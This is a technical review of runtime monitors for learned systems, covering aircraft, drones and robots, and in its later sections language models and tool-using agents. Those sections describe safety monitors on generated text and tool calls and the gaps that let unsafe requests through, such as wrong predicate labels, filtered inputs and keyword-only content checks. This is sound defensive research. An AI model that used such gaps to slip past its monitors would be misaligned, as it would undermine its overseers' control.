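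Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet for 105 steps. They took one flight and added random noise to every altitude reading, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. At step 100, a recurrent network predicted the last five steps. With 2,000 calibration flights and δ = 0.2, an estimated shift of 0.142 raised the threshold from the 1,601st smallest score to the 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached its target of 80 per cent correct bounds only with the raised threshold. The indirect methods reached it even without raising the threshold, because they are more conservative.

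The figure of 0.142 is the distance between the scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the trajectories. Over 106 readings, those two noise levels put the trajectories about 0.7 apart, and a designer who knew only that distance could not have obtained a finite bound with δ = 0.2. However, estimating the distance between scores requires recordings from the deployed system. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 trajectories from each distribution to validate the method, but a designer with 1,000 real flights could calibrate on them instead. For practical use, Zhao and colleagues suggest treating *ε* as a tuning parameter, in which case the guarantee depends on how well the designer guesses the distance.

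In a second test, a simulated robot arm carried a box past a human inspector, and the formula limited the speed of the box near that person. The shift moved the starting area by 1 cm in each direction. The indirect methods again exceeded 80 per cent. But the researchers left out every run in which the arm failed to grasp the box, so the test provides no evidence about failed grasps, which are probably the most common failure.

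### Formulas about a group of drones

A requirement for a swarm can depend on which drones are close enough to communicate. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which adds operators that refer to a network of agents. For example, "somewhere within distance *d*" holds for a drone if a network path no longer than *d* connects it to a drone that satisfies the given condition.

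In the simulations, drone 1 must avoid the ground and 14 obstacles, reach a goal area, and stay in contact with an observer on the ground. The observer can reach only drones at or below 50 m, but drone 2 relays messages between all the others. The formula therefore requires that drone 1, or some drone within a communication time of 6 from it, always be at or below 50 m. Communication time is 0.2 times distance, so a time of 6 corresponds to a path of 30 m.

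A small forecast error can greatly change the value of such a formula. Suppose drone 1 is at an altitude of 60 m and its only contact below 50 m is drone 2, which is 29 m away at an altitude of 48 m. The "somewhere" operator takes the best margin, which is 2. If drone 2 drifts 2 m farther away, it loses contact, only drone 1 itself still counts, and the value falls to −10. The direct method accounts for such jumps because it compares the final values. The argument for the indirect methods seems not to account for them, because it relies on the assumption that higher margins for all predicates cannot lower the value of the formula. This is true only while the links between drones stay the same.

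The researchers used drone swarms with a reference speed of 6 for training and calibration, and swarms with a speed of 5.9 for testing. At step 50 of 120, a recurrent network predicted the remaining positions. Each of 50 repetitions used 500 calibration runs and 100 test runs, with δ = 0.2. Although the speeds differed by less than 2 per cent, the estimated shift was 0.140 for five drones, 0.077 for seven and 0.145 for ten. With five drones, the direct method missed the target of 80 per cent correct bounds unless the threshold allowed for the shift. The indirect methods exceeded the target with either threshold.

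| Method | Calibration, 5 drones | Calibration, 10 drones | Each test run, 5 drones | Each test run, 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22.6 s | 47.0 s | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| Indirect, state errors | 0.09 s | 0.18 s | 3.1 s | 7.8 s |
| Indirect, predicate errors | 11.4 s | 22.9 s | 0.09 s | 0.19 s |

These times do not include computing the forecast. Calibration happens before the flight, so the time it takes matters less than the time per run. The variant based on state errors must search for the worst position around every prediction, and several seconds may be too long for a swarm approaching an obstacle.

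Zhao and colleagues also compared three predictors on five drones in one experiment, assuming a shift of 0.217 and using δ = 0.3. With the earlier δ of 0.2, this shift would have left no finite threshold. Against a target of 70 per cent, the direct method's bounds were correct in 78 per cent of test runs with the recurrent network, 69 per cent with a convolutional network and 87 per cent with a transformer. With 100 runs, the convolutional network's one-point shortfall is well within chance. The transformer made the worst forecasts, and although the guarantee holds even with a poor predictor, its bounds were so low that they gave little information about individual runs. The indirect methods were correct in every run with all three predictors, which also suggests that their bounds were much lower than necessary.

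### Learning when to trust a component

These methods need a forecast of the system's motion. Another approach is to learn in advance the conditions under which a component tends to fail, and to check only for those during operation. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) does this with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with learned components in simulation. The paper's example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to help keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline, the same task as in He and Schumann's study.

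The engineers first describe the possible conditions as a probability distribution. In this case, the time of day ranged from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., it rained in a third of the runs, and the aircraft started up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, at an angle of up to 30 degrees. VerifAI draws conditions from this distribution, runs the flight simulator and evaluates a temporal formula on each run. Here the formula required the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.

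The toolkit then turns the runs into training examples, keeping only information that the aircraft can measure reliably in operation. Torfah and colleagues advise against giving this monitor the camera images or TaxiNet's output, because it is supposed to check them. Each example covers a short window of a run and is labeled "safe" if the formula was true in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps after the window. The 5-step gap leaves time to react, and requiring only 8 of 10 steps prevents brief deviations from changing the label.

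An algorithm learned a decision tree from 500 simulations. The tree is a series of simple questions about the conditions, and the answers lead to either "alarm" or "no alarm". The researchers weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Even a coarse division of time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks gives 6,144 combinations, far more than the 500 simulations, so the tree has to generalise from the simulated conditions.

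One version of the monitor used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in TaxiNet. It raised far fewer under heavy cloud, when there was no shadow. Shadows also caused errors in He and Schumann's network.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues added the skid marks to the inputs and lengthened the window to 10 steps. The new monitor raised an alarm after 10 steps on a marked stretch and handed control to a simple stand-in for a human pilot, which steered back to the centre. The monitor returned control to TaxiNet once the aircraft had left the stretch.

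The study illustrates the failure and its repair with example runs, but gives no missed-detection or false-alarm rates. The main weakness of the approach is that it depends on people choosing the right inputs. The earlier version could not warn of skid marks because its inputs did not include them, and a real runway may have other features that the simulator lacks. An aircraft also needs a trustworthy source for each input. For skid marks, this might be a recent map of the runway, since the aircraft's own camera network is the component in doubt.

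### Estimating the risk of a hidden state

Sometimes no sensor directly measures the condition that matters, such as whether a vehicle beside the runway is about to cross it. A hidden Markov model describes such a situation with a set of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probabilities of the observations in each state. The monitor keeps a probability for every hidden state and updates it with each observation. The risk is the probability that the system will violate the requirement within the next *h* steps.

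Suppose a person near the drone's landing pad is standing still, and the model gives a probability of 0.1 that they start walking towards it in the next step. The drone's noisy distance estimate then falls. This has a probability of 0.8 if the person is walking and 0.2 if they are not. The probability that they are walking is now

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

If a walking person has a 0.6 probability of reaching the pad before the drone lands, and a standing person has a 0.02 probability, the risk is 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.02, or about 0.20. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.25 would let the drone continue.

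The figure of 0.1 usually comes from a limited number of recordings and may be wrong. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) therefore learn an interval for each transition probability. The monitor calculates the highest risk of any model within these intervals. If the probability of starting to walk lies between 0.05 and 0.20, and the other values are exact, the risk lies between 0.12 and 0.31. The monitor uses 0.31 and raises an alarm. Skurka and colleagues show that the monitor can compare the highest risk with a threshold in polynomial time, although the intervals contain infinitely many models.

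The learning method starts with a wide interval for each transition's probability, such as 0.01 to 0.99, because almost nothing is known yet. It weights this interval as if it came from a few imaginary observations and averages it with the observed counts. Suppose the weight is 10, and in 90 visits to a state the system made a certain transition 9 times. The lower end becomes (10 × 0.01 + 9)/100 = 0.091, and the upper end becomes (10 × 0.99 + 9)/100 = 0.189. With 990 visits and 99 transitions, the interval shrinks to between 0.099 and 0.109. If new data contradict the current interval, the method gives the old values less weight.

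Transitions from rare states keep wide intervals, so the monitor is conservative where it has little data. The method computes the lowest and highest risk for each observation sequence in a sample. If the two are far apart, it runs more simulations near that sequence, to avoid recording more of what the model already covers.

Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that knows those probabilities. They also prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of simulations grows without limit, but this does not establish how likely the intervals are to contain the true probabilities after a limited number of simulations. Both proofs require the engineers to know the right states and which transitions are possible.

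The tests included a landing aircraft with vehicles on the ground, two robots avoiding each other, and a game of snakes and ladders. On one version of the robot task, a monitor that used single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the test sequences, usually slightly, whereas the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The interval monitor's missed-detection rate was at or below the ideal monitor's at nearly every alarm threshold, except on a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers hid some state variables from the learner. The interval monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's on the smaller airport task.

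Monitors that learned the risk directly from observations, without a model, did much worse. One of these combined a neural network with conformal prediction, but its designers intended it for systems without random motion, so the comparison is weak evidence against the method in general.

The approach scales poorly to large models. For the largest airport task, with 21,520 states, learning did not finish within 12 hours. For another airport task, with 10,760 states, every monitor was far from the ideal one. On a robot task with 2,161 states, learning took about two minutes. Each risk estimate on that task took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for single probabilities.

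### Separating the observed past from the forecast

Many autonomous vehicles already forecast their own motion, because their planners simulate several manoeuvres before choosing one. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, proposes checking these candidates with Split Linear Temporal Logic (SplitLTL). Each rule pairs a condition on the observed past with a requirement on the predicted future. The requirement applies only if the past condition is true.

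For the drone, a rule could pair "the network lost the pad within the last three seconds" with "always (altitude above 5 m)". While the network has the pad in view, the planner may consider a descent. After a loss, the monitor rejects every candidate that goes below 5 m, and the planner chooses among the rest. An ordinary temporal formula of the form "if *past*, then *future*" means the same thing, but the fixed division makes clear which part concerns facts and which concerns predictions.

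The monitor processes the observed past one step at a time and checks each forecast backwards from its last state. The formula "(not descending) until (a pad is in view)" holds at a given step if a pad is in view there, or if the drone is not descending and the formula holds at the next step. A monitor that works backwards has already evaluated the formula at the next step, so it needs to store only one bit. Ulus can therefore use the same fast library, Reelay, for both the past and the forecasts.

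Speed matters because a planner may produce thousands of candidates with hundreds of states each. Reelay takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. At 100 nanoseconds, checking 1,000 candidates of 300 states takes about 30 milliseconds. The paper reports no experiment on a vehicle, so it is unknown how often the filter would remove dangerous manoeuvres or reject every candidate.

SplitLTL also treats each forecast as correct. Engineers could add a safety margin from conformal prediction, for example by requiring a predicted altitude of 6.6 m instead of 5 m. But a planner that picks the best of 1,000 candidates will tend to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. A margin calibrated on ordinary forecasts would then be too small, so engineers would have to calibrate it on the manoeuvres the planner selects.

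### What each method has to assume

| Monitor | Main assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal forecast | New runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | More bounds are wrong than δ allows |
| Robust conformal forecast | The shift is at most *ε*, which is smaller than δ | The guarantee weakens by the excess |
| Decision tree on operating conditions | The simulator is realistic, and the inputs include every condition that matters | The component stays in control where it fails |
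| Interval Markov model | The states are right, and the intervals contain the true probabilities | The estimated risk may be too low |
| SplitLTL | The forecasts are accurate | The planner may choose a manoeuvre that breaks the rule |

The conformal methods assume the least about how the system works, and they are the only ones here that give a numerical guarantee from a limited number of runs. However, that guarantee is an average over flights. A Markov model estimates the risk given the sequence of observations in the current flight, which is more useful to an operator, but only if someone can list the relevant states. Listing them is practical for two robots on a grid, but probably not for everything that might happen around a landing pad in a city.

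The conformal studies also assume that the monitor has the system's exact state up to the present. If the drone's position comes from its camera network, the forecast starts from an estimate that may be wrong. The designers could include this error in the direct method by computing *ρ̂* from the network's estimates and *ρ* from independently measured positions. Only the calibration flights would then need an accurate external tracking system.

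## Learned checks on language models and software agents

When the monitored system is a language model, the trace consists of text. If the model works as a software agent, the trace also contains tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to send an email or delete a file. A tool call has a name and arguments, so ordinary code can turn it into a predicate. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the rule "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed", which needs two such predicates and the "until" operator. Another rule in the paper requires the agent to greet the customer warmly before doing anything else. A temporal formula can express this order too, but no tool call records whether a greeting was warm, an answer is harmful or a report contains private data. Checking these properties requires reading the text, and at run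 time another trained model often does this.

Temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying such agents, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which turns the messages of a conversation into predicates and checks formulas about the order in which they occurred. As with the drone's missed frames, this logic cannot express a limit on an error rate over a moving window, which requires a language that supports counting.

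### A threshold on generated text

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks text while a language model generates it. A step may be a token (a word or part of a word), a stage in a chain of reasoning or a whole reply in a conversation. After each step *t*, a second model, the verifier, reads the prompt and the text so far and outputs a score *s*ₜ, such as its estimated probability that the text is safe. Lower scores are worse, the reverse of an anomaly score, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where *s*ₜ falls below a threshold *λ*.

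The false-alarm risk refers to the whole sequence:

*R*(*λ*) = P(*s*ₜ < *λ* at one or more steps | the sequence is safe).

If a correct solution scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95 and *λ* is 0.5, the monitor raises a false alarm at the second step, even though the score rises again at the third. Only the lowest score in each sequence matters, just as only the highest anomaly score of each landing mattered.

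The simpler of two calibration rules applies the conformal ranking described earlier to these lowest scores. With 99 safe calibration sequences and a permitted risk *ε* of 0.1, it allows up to nine of them to trigger an alarm. The stricter rule requires an upper confidence bound on the risk to stay within *ε*, so the limit holds for all but a share *δ* of calibration sets, not just on average. For the same 99 sequences and *δ* = 0.1, the researchers' bound allows only four alarms, which lowers the threshold, so the monitor misses more unsafe sequences.

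Designers who have labelled unsafe sequences can instead limit the missed-detection rate by choosing the lowest threshold that catches enough of those sequences. Mona Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitor for language models with such a guarantee. In their test, the missed-detection rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. A single threshold can satisfy limits on both error rates only if the verifier separates safe from unsafe text well enough.

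The researchers used three data sets.

| Data set | Monitored text | Verifier | Counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained to grade steps of reasoning | Wrong final answer |
| FineHarm | Single replies | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the training part of FineHarm | Harmful reply |
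| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful replies | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Attempt rated as successful |

They compared the two rules with two versions of e-valuator, a method that trains a classifier for each step. The classifiers estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing sequence than in a successful one. One version treats this ratio like the gambler's capital and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/*ε*. Ville's inequality holds for the true ratio, but the classifiers only approximate that ratio, and on Mistral's solutions this version exceeded its false-alarm limit when the limit was set to 5 or 10 per cent. The other version sets its alarm level using held-out successful sequences and stayed within its limits, as did both simple thresholds.

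On the mathematics problems, the stricter threshold rule detected about as many wrong solutions as the second version of e-valuator. The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than e-valuator did. The timing comparison covers only the wrong solutions each monitor detected, so some of e-valuator's late alarms may be for errors that the thresholds missed.

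The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. On FineHarm, the monitors detected nearly all harmful replies, but with Llama Guard on the red-teaming conversations they detected less than 80 per cent. The two data sets differ in more than the verifier, but Mona Schirmer and colleagues also compared two scores on the same Mistral solutions. At a permitted false-alarm risk of about 30 per cent, the monitor caught over 90 per cent of wrong solutions when it used the trained verifier's score, and about half when it used the lowest probability that Mistral had assigned to any token in a step.

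A monitor that meets its guarantee can still produce mostly false alarms when few solutions are wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of wrong solutions and flags 10 per cent of correct ones. In 1,000 solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In 1,000 by Mistral, which is usually wrong, it would raise 592 correct alarms and 26 false ones.

The fixed threshold also does not adjust for text length, so a threshold calibrated on short answers could break its limit when users start asking for long ones.

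### One monitor for order, another for content

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, runs two monitors beside an agent that responds to computer incidents, because a score for each text does not show whether an agent had permission to act. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a repair and sends a report.

The temporal monitor uses Reelay, the library Ulus chose for checking forecasts. It permits a repair only if an approval occurred within the last six observations and a checkpoint within the last three. It also rejects a report if the predicate "secret" is true. A separate function supplies the predicate's value, and the monitor never receives the report's text.

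The content monitor receives the text and the destination but no history. It checks that the destination is on a list of permitted addresses and rejects any text containing the string `INTERNAL_API_KEY=`. This string search is programmed, not learned, and Ferrando describes it as a stand-in for a content rule. It would pass a report containing a customer's home address.

Ferrando tested the monitors on seven fixed sequences of actions, without a language model. They contained 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe.

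| Unsafe request | Temporal monitor alone | Content monitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without approval | Blocked | Missed |
| Repair with an approval that is too old | Blocked | Missed |
| Report to an address not on the list | Missed | Blocked |
| Report with a secret (two cases) | Blocked | Blocked |
| Report with a secret, wrongly labelled as free of secrets | Missed | Blocked |

Together, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. Ferrando constructed both the rules and the requests that break them, so the result shows that the monitors complement each other but does not estimate an error rate for real agents. For the mislabelled report, the formula was correct but a predicate was wrong, and the second monitor caught the error only because it read the text itself. Four further runs used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with the temporal monitor.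 All four went as intended, but they are too few to show much about how often a model would make an unsafe request.

The same formula can enforce a different rule when the monitor's input changes. In another test, a report required an approval for the same incident. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the temporal monitor's input, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as permission to report on incident B. When the monitor received only the reporting tool's events, it had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports. Filtering also affects the limit of six observations. If designers discard diagnostic events to save work, an approval that was eight observations old may be counted as five observations old and therefore recent.

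Permanent verdicts cause a different problem when a monitor can block requests. The first unapproved request permanently violates the rule "never request a repair without approval", even if the monitor blocks the repair. If the monitor then blocks every later request because the rule has been violated, the agent can do nothing more. With Ferrando's formula, the monitor instead checks each request against the relevant history, so the agent could still send a harmless report after the monitor had blocked one containing a secret.

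### Verdicts that only presume

A content check is usually less certain than a check on the order of tool calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reflects this difference in its verdicts. It uses separate monitors for location, order and content, and ranks four verdicts from best to worst as satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The combined verdict is the worst of the three monitors' verdicts. A content check based on a heuristic is limited to the two "presumably" verdicts. Here "presumably" means that the check is unreliable, whereas in the earlier example of the lost landing pad it meant that later events could change the verdict.

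One of their agents plans medical flights. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may not carry ammunition across the front line. In the test case, the manifest's cargo field contains only "cargo", and the ammunition appears in a free-text note. The content monitor must find it there, the temporal monitor must keep a record that the marking is in force, and the location monitor must determine that the flight crosses the line. Operators can set the system to block such a flight on a presumed violation or to ask a person.

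With no monitor, all nine rule-breaking sequences succeeded in each of two military settings. With all three monitors and the stricter configuration, none succeeded, and the system refused none of the nine harmless sequences in either setting. However, the content monitor only matched words against a fixed list. Kekatos and colleagues intended a calibrated classifier to do this job but did not build one, so the experiment does not show how well a learned content check would work.

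### A language model that only labels

TRAC, the system of Alamdari and colleagues, uses a language model to decide which predicates hold after each step. A conventional program then uses these labels to rewrite the formula being monitored into what remains to be satisfied. For example, once the model labels a step as a pick-up, the rule "eventually pick up the parcel, and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down". The monitor outputs "satisfied" if the formula reduces to "true" and "violated" if it reduces to "false". The researchers prove that these verdicts are correct if every label is right.

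The evaluation of TRAC used records of language-model agents in three simulated settings: delivering parcels by truck, cooking a meal and carrying out a science experiment. For comparison, other language models acted as judges, reading the same records and the rules in plain English and listing the violations. Over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 scores, and even small labelling models did better than the largest judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that they had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising them.

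A separate test with random events supports this explanation. The models had to determine whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and at longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this formula at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy on a more complex formula also fell as the gap grew.

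The comparison measures labelling errors but not mistakes in translating a rule into a formula, because the reference verdicts came from TRAC itself with perfect labels. The simulators also supplied clear facts to label, but a rule about a warm greeting would depend on a less clear-cut judgment. The judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, had no tools. A current model that could write and run a short program might handle the order of events much better.

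### Learned probabilities for an agent's next steps

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that engineers should build and enforce monitors with formal methods but may use language models to predict what comes next. One version of TRAC follows a similar division, sampling possible continuations from the agent and checking how many break a rule within three steps.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns the probabilities from recorded runs instead. Experts choose predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of their values is a state. The system counts how often one state follows another. In the household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 visits to the starting state, or about 17 per cent. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition the experts consider possible, so that a rare event does not get a probability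 of zero. The resulting Markov model has a single probability for each transition, whereas Skurka and colleagues learn intervals.

For a rule with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. Suppose a car must set off within a certain time after a traffic light turns green, and the model gives it a 0.2 probability of doing so at each step. With four steps left, the probability of meeting the deadline is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. With three steps left, it is 0.49, so a monitor that requires a minimum of 0.5 would raise an alarm.

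Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, an automated driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, each ending in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. But in one scenario with a red light, the average warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, and 15 seconds ahead at 0.7. The longest warning at a setting without false alarms was 15.8 seconds. The researchers built each model from only 30 runs, which they acknowledge is well below what a formal guarantee would require.

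ProbGuard also monitored a household agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. When the probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, ProbGuard added a warning to the agent's prompt that named the rule, the current state and the risky transition. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent completed 80 per cent as many tasks as it did without the monitor. The agent still chose its own actions, so the warning's effect depends on how well the language model follows such advice. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with the warning.

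## How many errors the monitors catch

ProbGuard's safety and task-completion results measure the household agent and its monitor together. A monitor's own detection and false-alarm rates can lead to a different conclusion, because some network errors do no harm and some false alarms ruin a whole mission.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guérin and three co-authors define three measures for the whole system. For each image, they consider what happens later in the run if the system acts on the network's output. The safety return *S* is lower the more harm follows, and the mission return *M* is higher the more of its task the system completes. The measures are averages over all images:

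- safety gain: *S* with the monitor minus *S* without it
- residual hazard: *S* with a network that is always right minus *S* with the monitor
- availability cost: *M* without the monitor minus *M* with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. Since nobody can calculate the exact consequences of every output, evaluators approximate these measures on labelled test data. The simplest approximation treats each image separately and every error as equally harmful. The safety gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, the residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and the availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct output.

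Suppose the drone's network processes ten images.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Alarm | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The monitor catches the errors on images 3 and 6, so the safety gain is 2/10, or 0.2. It misses the error on image 9, which gives a residual hazard of 0.1. The false alarms on images 5 and 8 give an availability cost of 0.2.

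Now suppose the drone was at 30 m for images 3 and 6, with plenty of time to correct its course, but 3 m above a parked van for image 9. If the evaluator assigns a harm of 0.1 to each of the first two errors and 1 to the third, the safety gain falls to 0.02 and the residual hazard stays at 0.1. The monitor still catches two of the three errors but removes only a sixth of the hazard.

Two experiments in the paper show similar gaps. In the first, a simulated car brakes for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible. The monitor did well when judged frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When it was judged by what happened to the car, its safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075, and its availability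 cost was 0.80. The first two of these figures are consistent with the monitor preventing four of eight accidents in the 53 runs. The availability cost was so high because an alarm ended the run, so a single early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time.

In the drone emergency landing test, the monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate landing zone, but only 34 per cent when they scored the zone the drone chose. If the monitor wrongly rejects the only good zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

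### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the image-by-image version of these measures to evaluate monitors for a network that locates the runway during a landing. The images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, taken from a public runway data set called LARD. The researchers removed about 36 per cent of the 12,212 training images because they showed the runway from outside the system's intended approach path. They trained the network, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 further runways.

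An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. A box was correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together, whereas most studies require 50 per cent. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the paper also reports that the network found 78.1 per cent of the runways. With one runway per image, that implies errors on at least 21.9 per cent.

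The monitor applies up to three checks in sequence:

- The operating-conditions check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended approach. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees. The check ignores the weather, for which the data set has no records.
- The out-of-distribution check measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
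- The out-of-model-scope check looks for signs that the network itself is wrong. It is a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output, built only from correct detections.

The last two columns below give the share of the network's errors that the monitor caught and the share of images that it rejected even though the network had got them right. Both are calculated from the published measures.

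| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Operating conditions + out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
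| Operating conditions + out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| Out-of-distribution + out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch errors and reject correct images at the same rate. The first two checks did only slightly better, and the small differences could be due to chance. Only the out-of-model-scope check clearly separated wrong outputs from right ones.

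Dario and colleagues regard the checks as complementary because the gains from combining them are close to the sum of the individual gains. This shows that the checks reject different images, but not that each finds its own kind of error. Together the three checks caught 48 per cent of the errors, slightly less than the 51 per cent or so that three unrelated random alarms with the same individual rates would have caught.

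With all three checks, the monitor rejected 41 per cent of the images, and about three in four alarms were false. The network was wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images the monitor accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent without a monitor. Without the out-of-distribution check, the monitor rejected only 28 per cent of the images, and the error rate among accepted images was 17.6 per cent.

These figures somewhat understate how well the operating-conditions check works, because it isn't meant to find errors. If it correctly rejects an image from outside the intended approach path but the network's output happened to be right, the availability cost still counts the rejection as a false alarm.

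In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The operating-conditions check could not detect the corruption because the recorded positions stayed the same. The table gives percentages calculated from some of the results.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Out-of-distribution check: errors caught / correct images rejected | Out-of-model-scope check: errors caught / correct images rejected |
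|---|---|---|---|
| Slight fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Slight noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The out-of-distribution check caught every error in noisy images because it rejected nearly all of the images. With slight noise, the network was right on 68 per cent of them, and the check rejected those too. Dario and colleagues accept these false alarms because they expect such corruption to be rare.

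Under strong noise, the out-of-model-scope check was more likely to reject an image the network had got right than one it had got wrong. This is probably because the check examines the boxes the network draws, and has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. Even on the uncorrupted test set, the reported detection figures imply that the network drew no box on at least 10 per cent of the images, which accounts for about half of all its errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

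### Unfamiliar input or wrong output

Guérin and colleagues argue that even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would be a poor safety monitor, because networks make mistakes on familiar inputs and often succeed on unfamiliar ones. They tested this by using labels that marked the unusual images to simulate a perfect detector. The tests covered 54 scenarios, with 27 sets of unusual images and two networks for each set.

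In some scenarios, the unusual images showed classes of object that the network had never learned, so it misclassified them all. The perfect detector rejected all of them, but in at least half of these scenarios it still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of ordinary ones, or when an attacker had manipulated them. In those scenarios it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

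With 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 at brightness factor 2 in the paper's brightness test, a detector that rejected all the brightened photographs and none of the originals would catch 196 of the network's errors and miss 63. It would also reject 804 correct answers, so four in five of its alarms would be false if the aim is to find errors.

Monitors also rank differently depending on what they have to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both network errors and unusual images. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but did not rank first at detecting unusual images. A designer who relied on the ranking for unusual images could therefore choose a monitor that catches fewer errors.

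One of the networks also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that accepts everything familiar would accept those errors. Removing the misclassified images before building a simple box monitor raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent and left the share of true alarms at 68 per cent. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also treats wrong outputs as what a monitor should catch, partly because classifiers make mistakes on their own training data.

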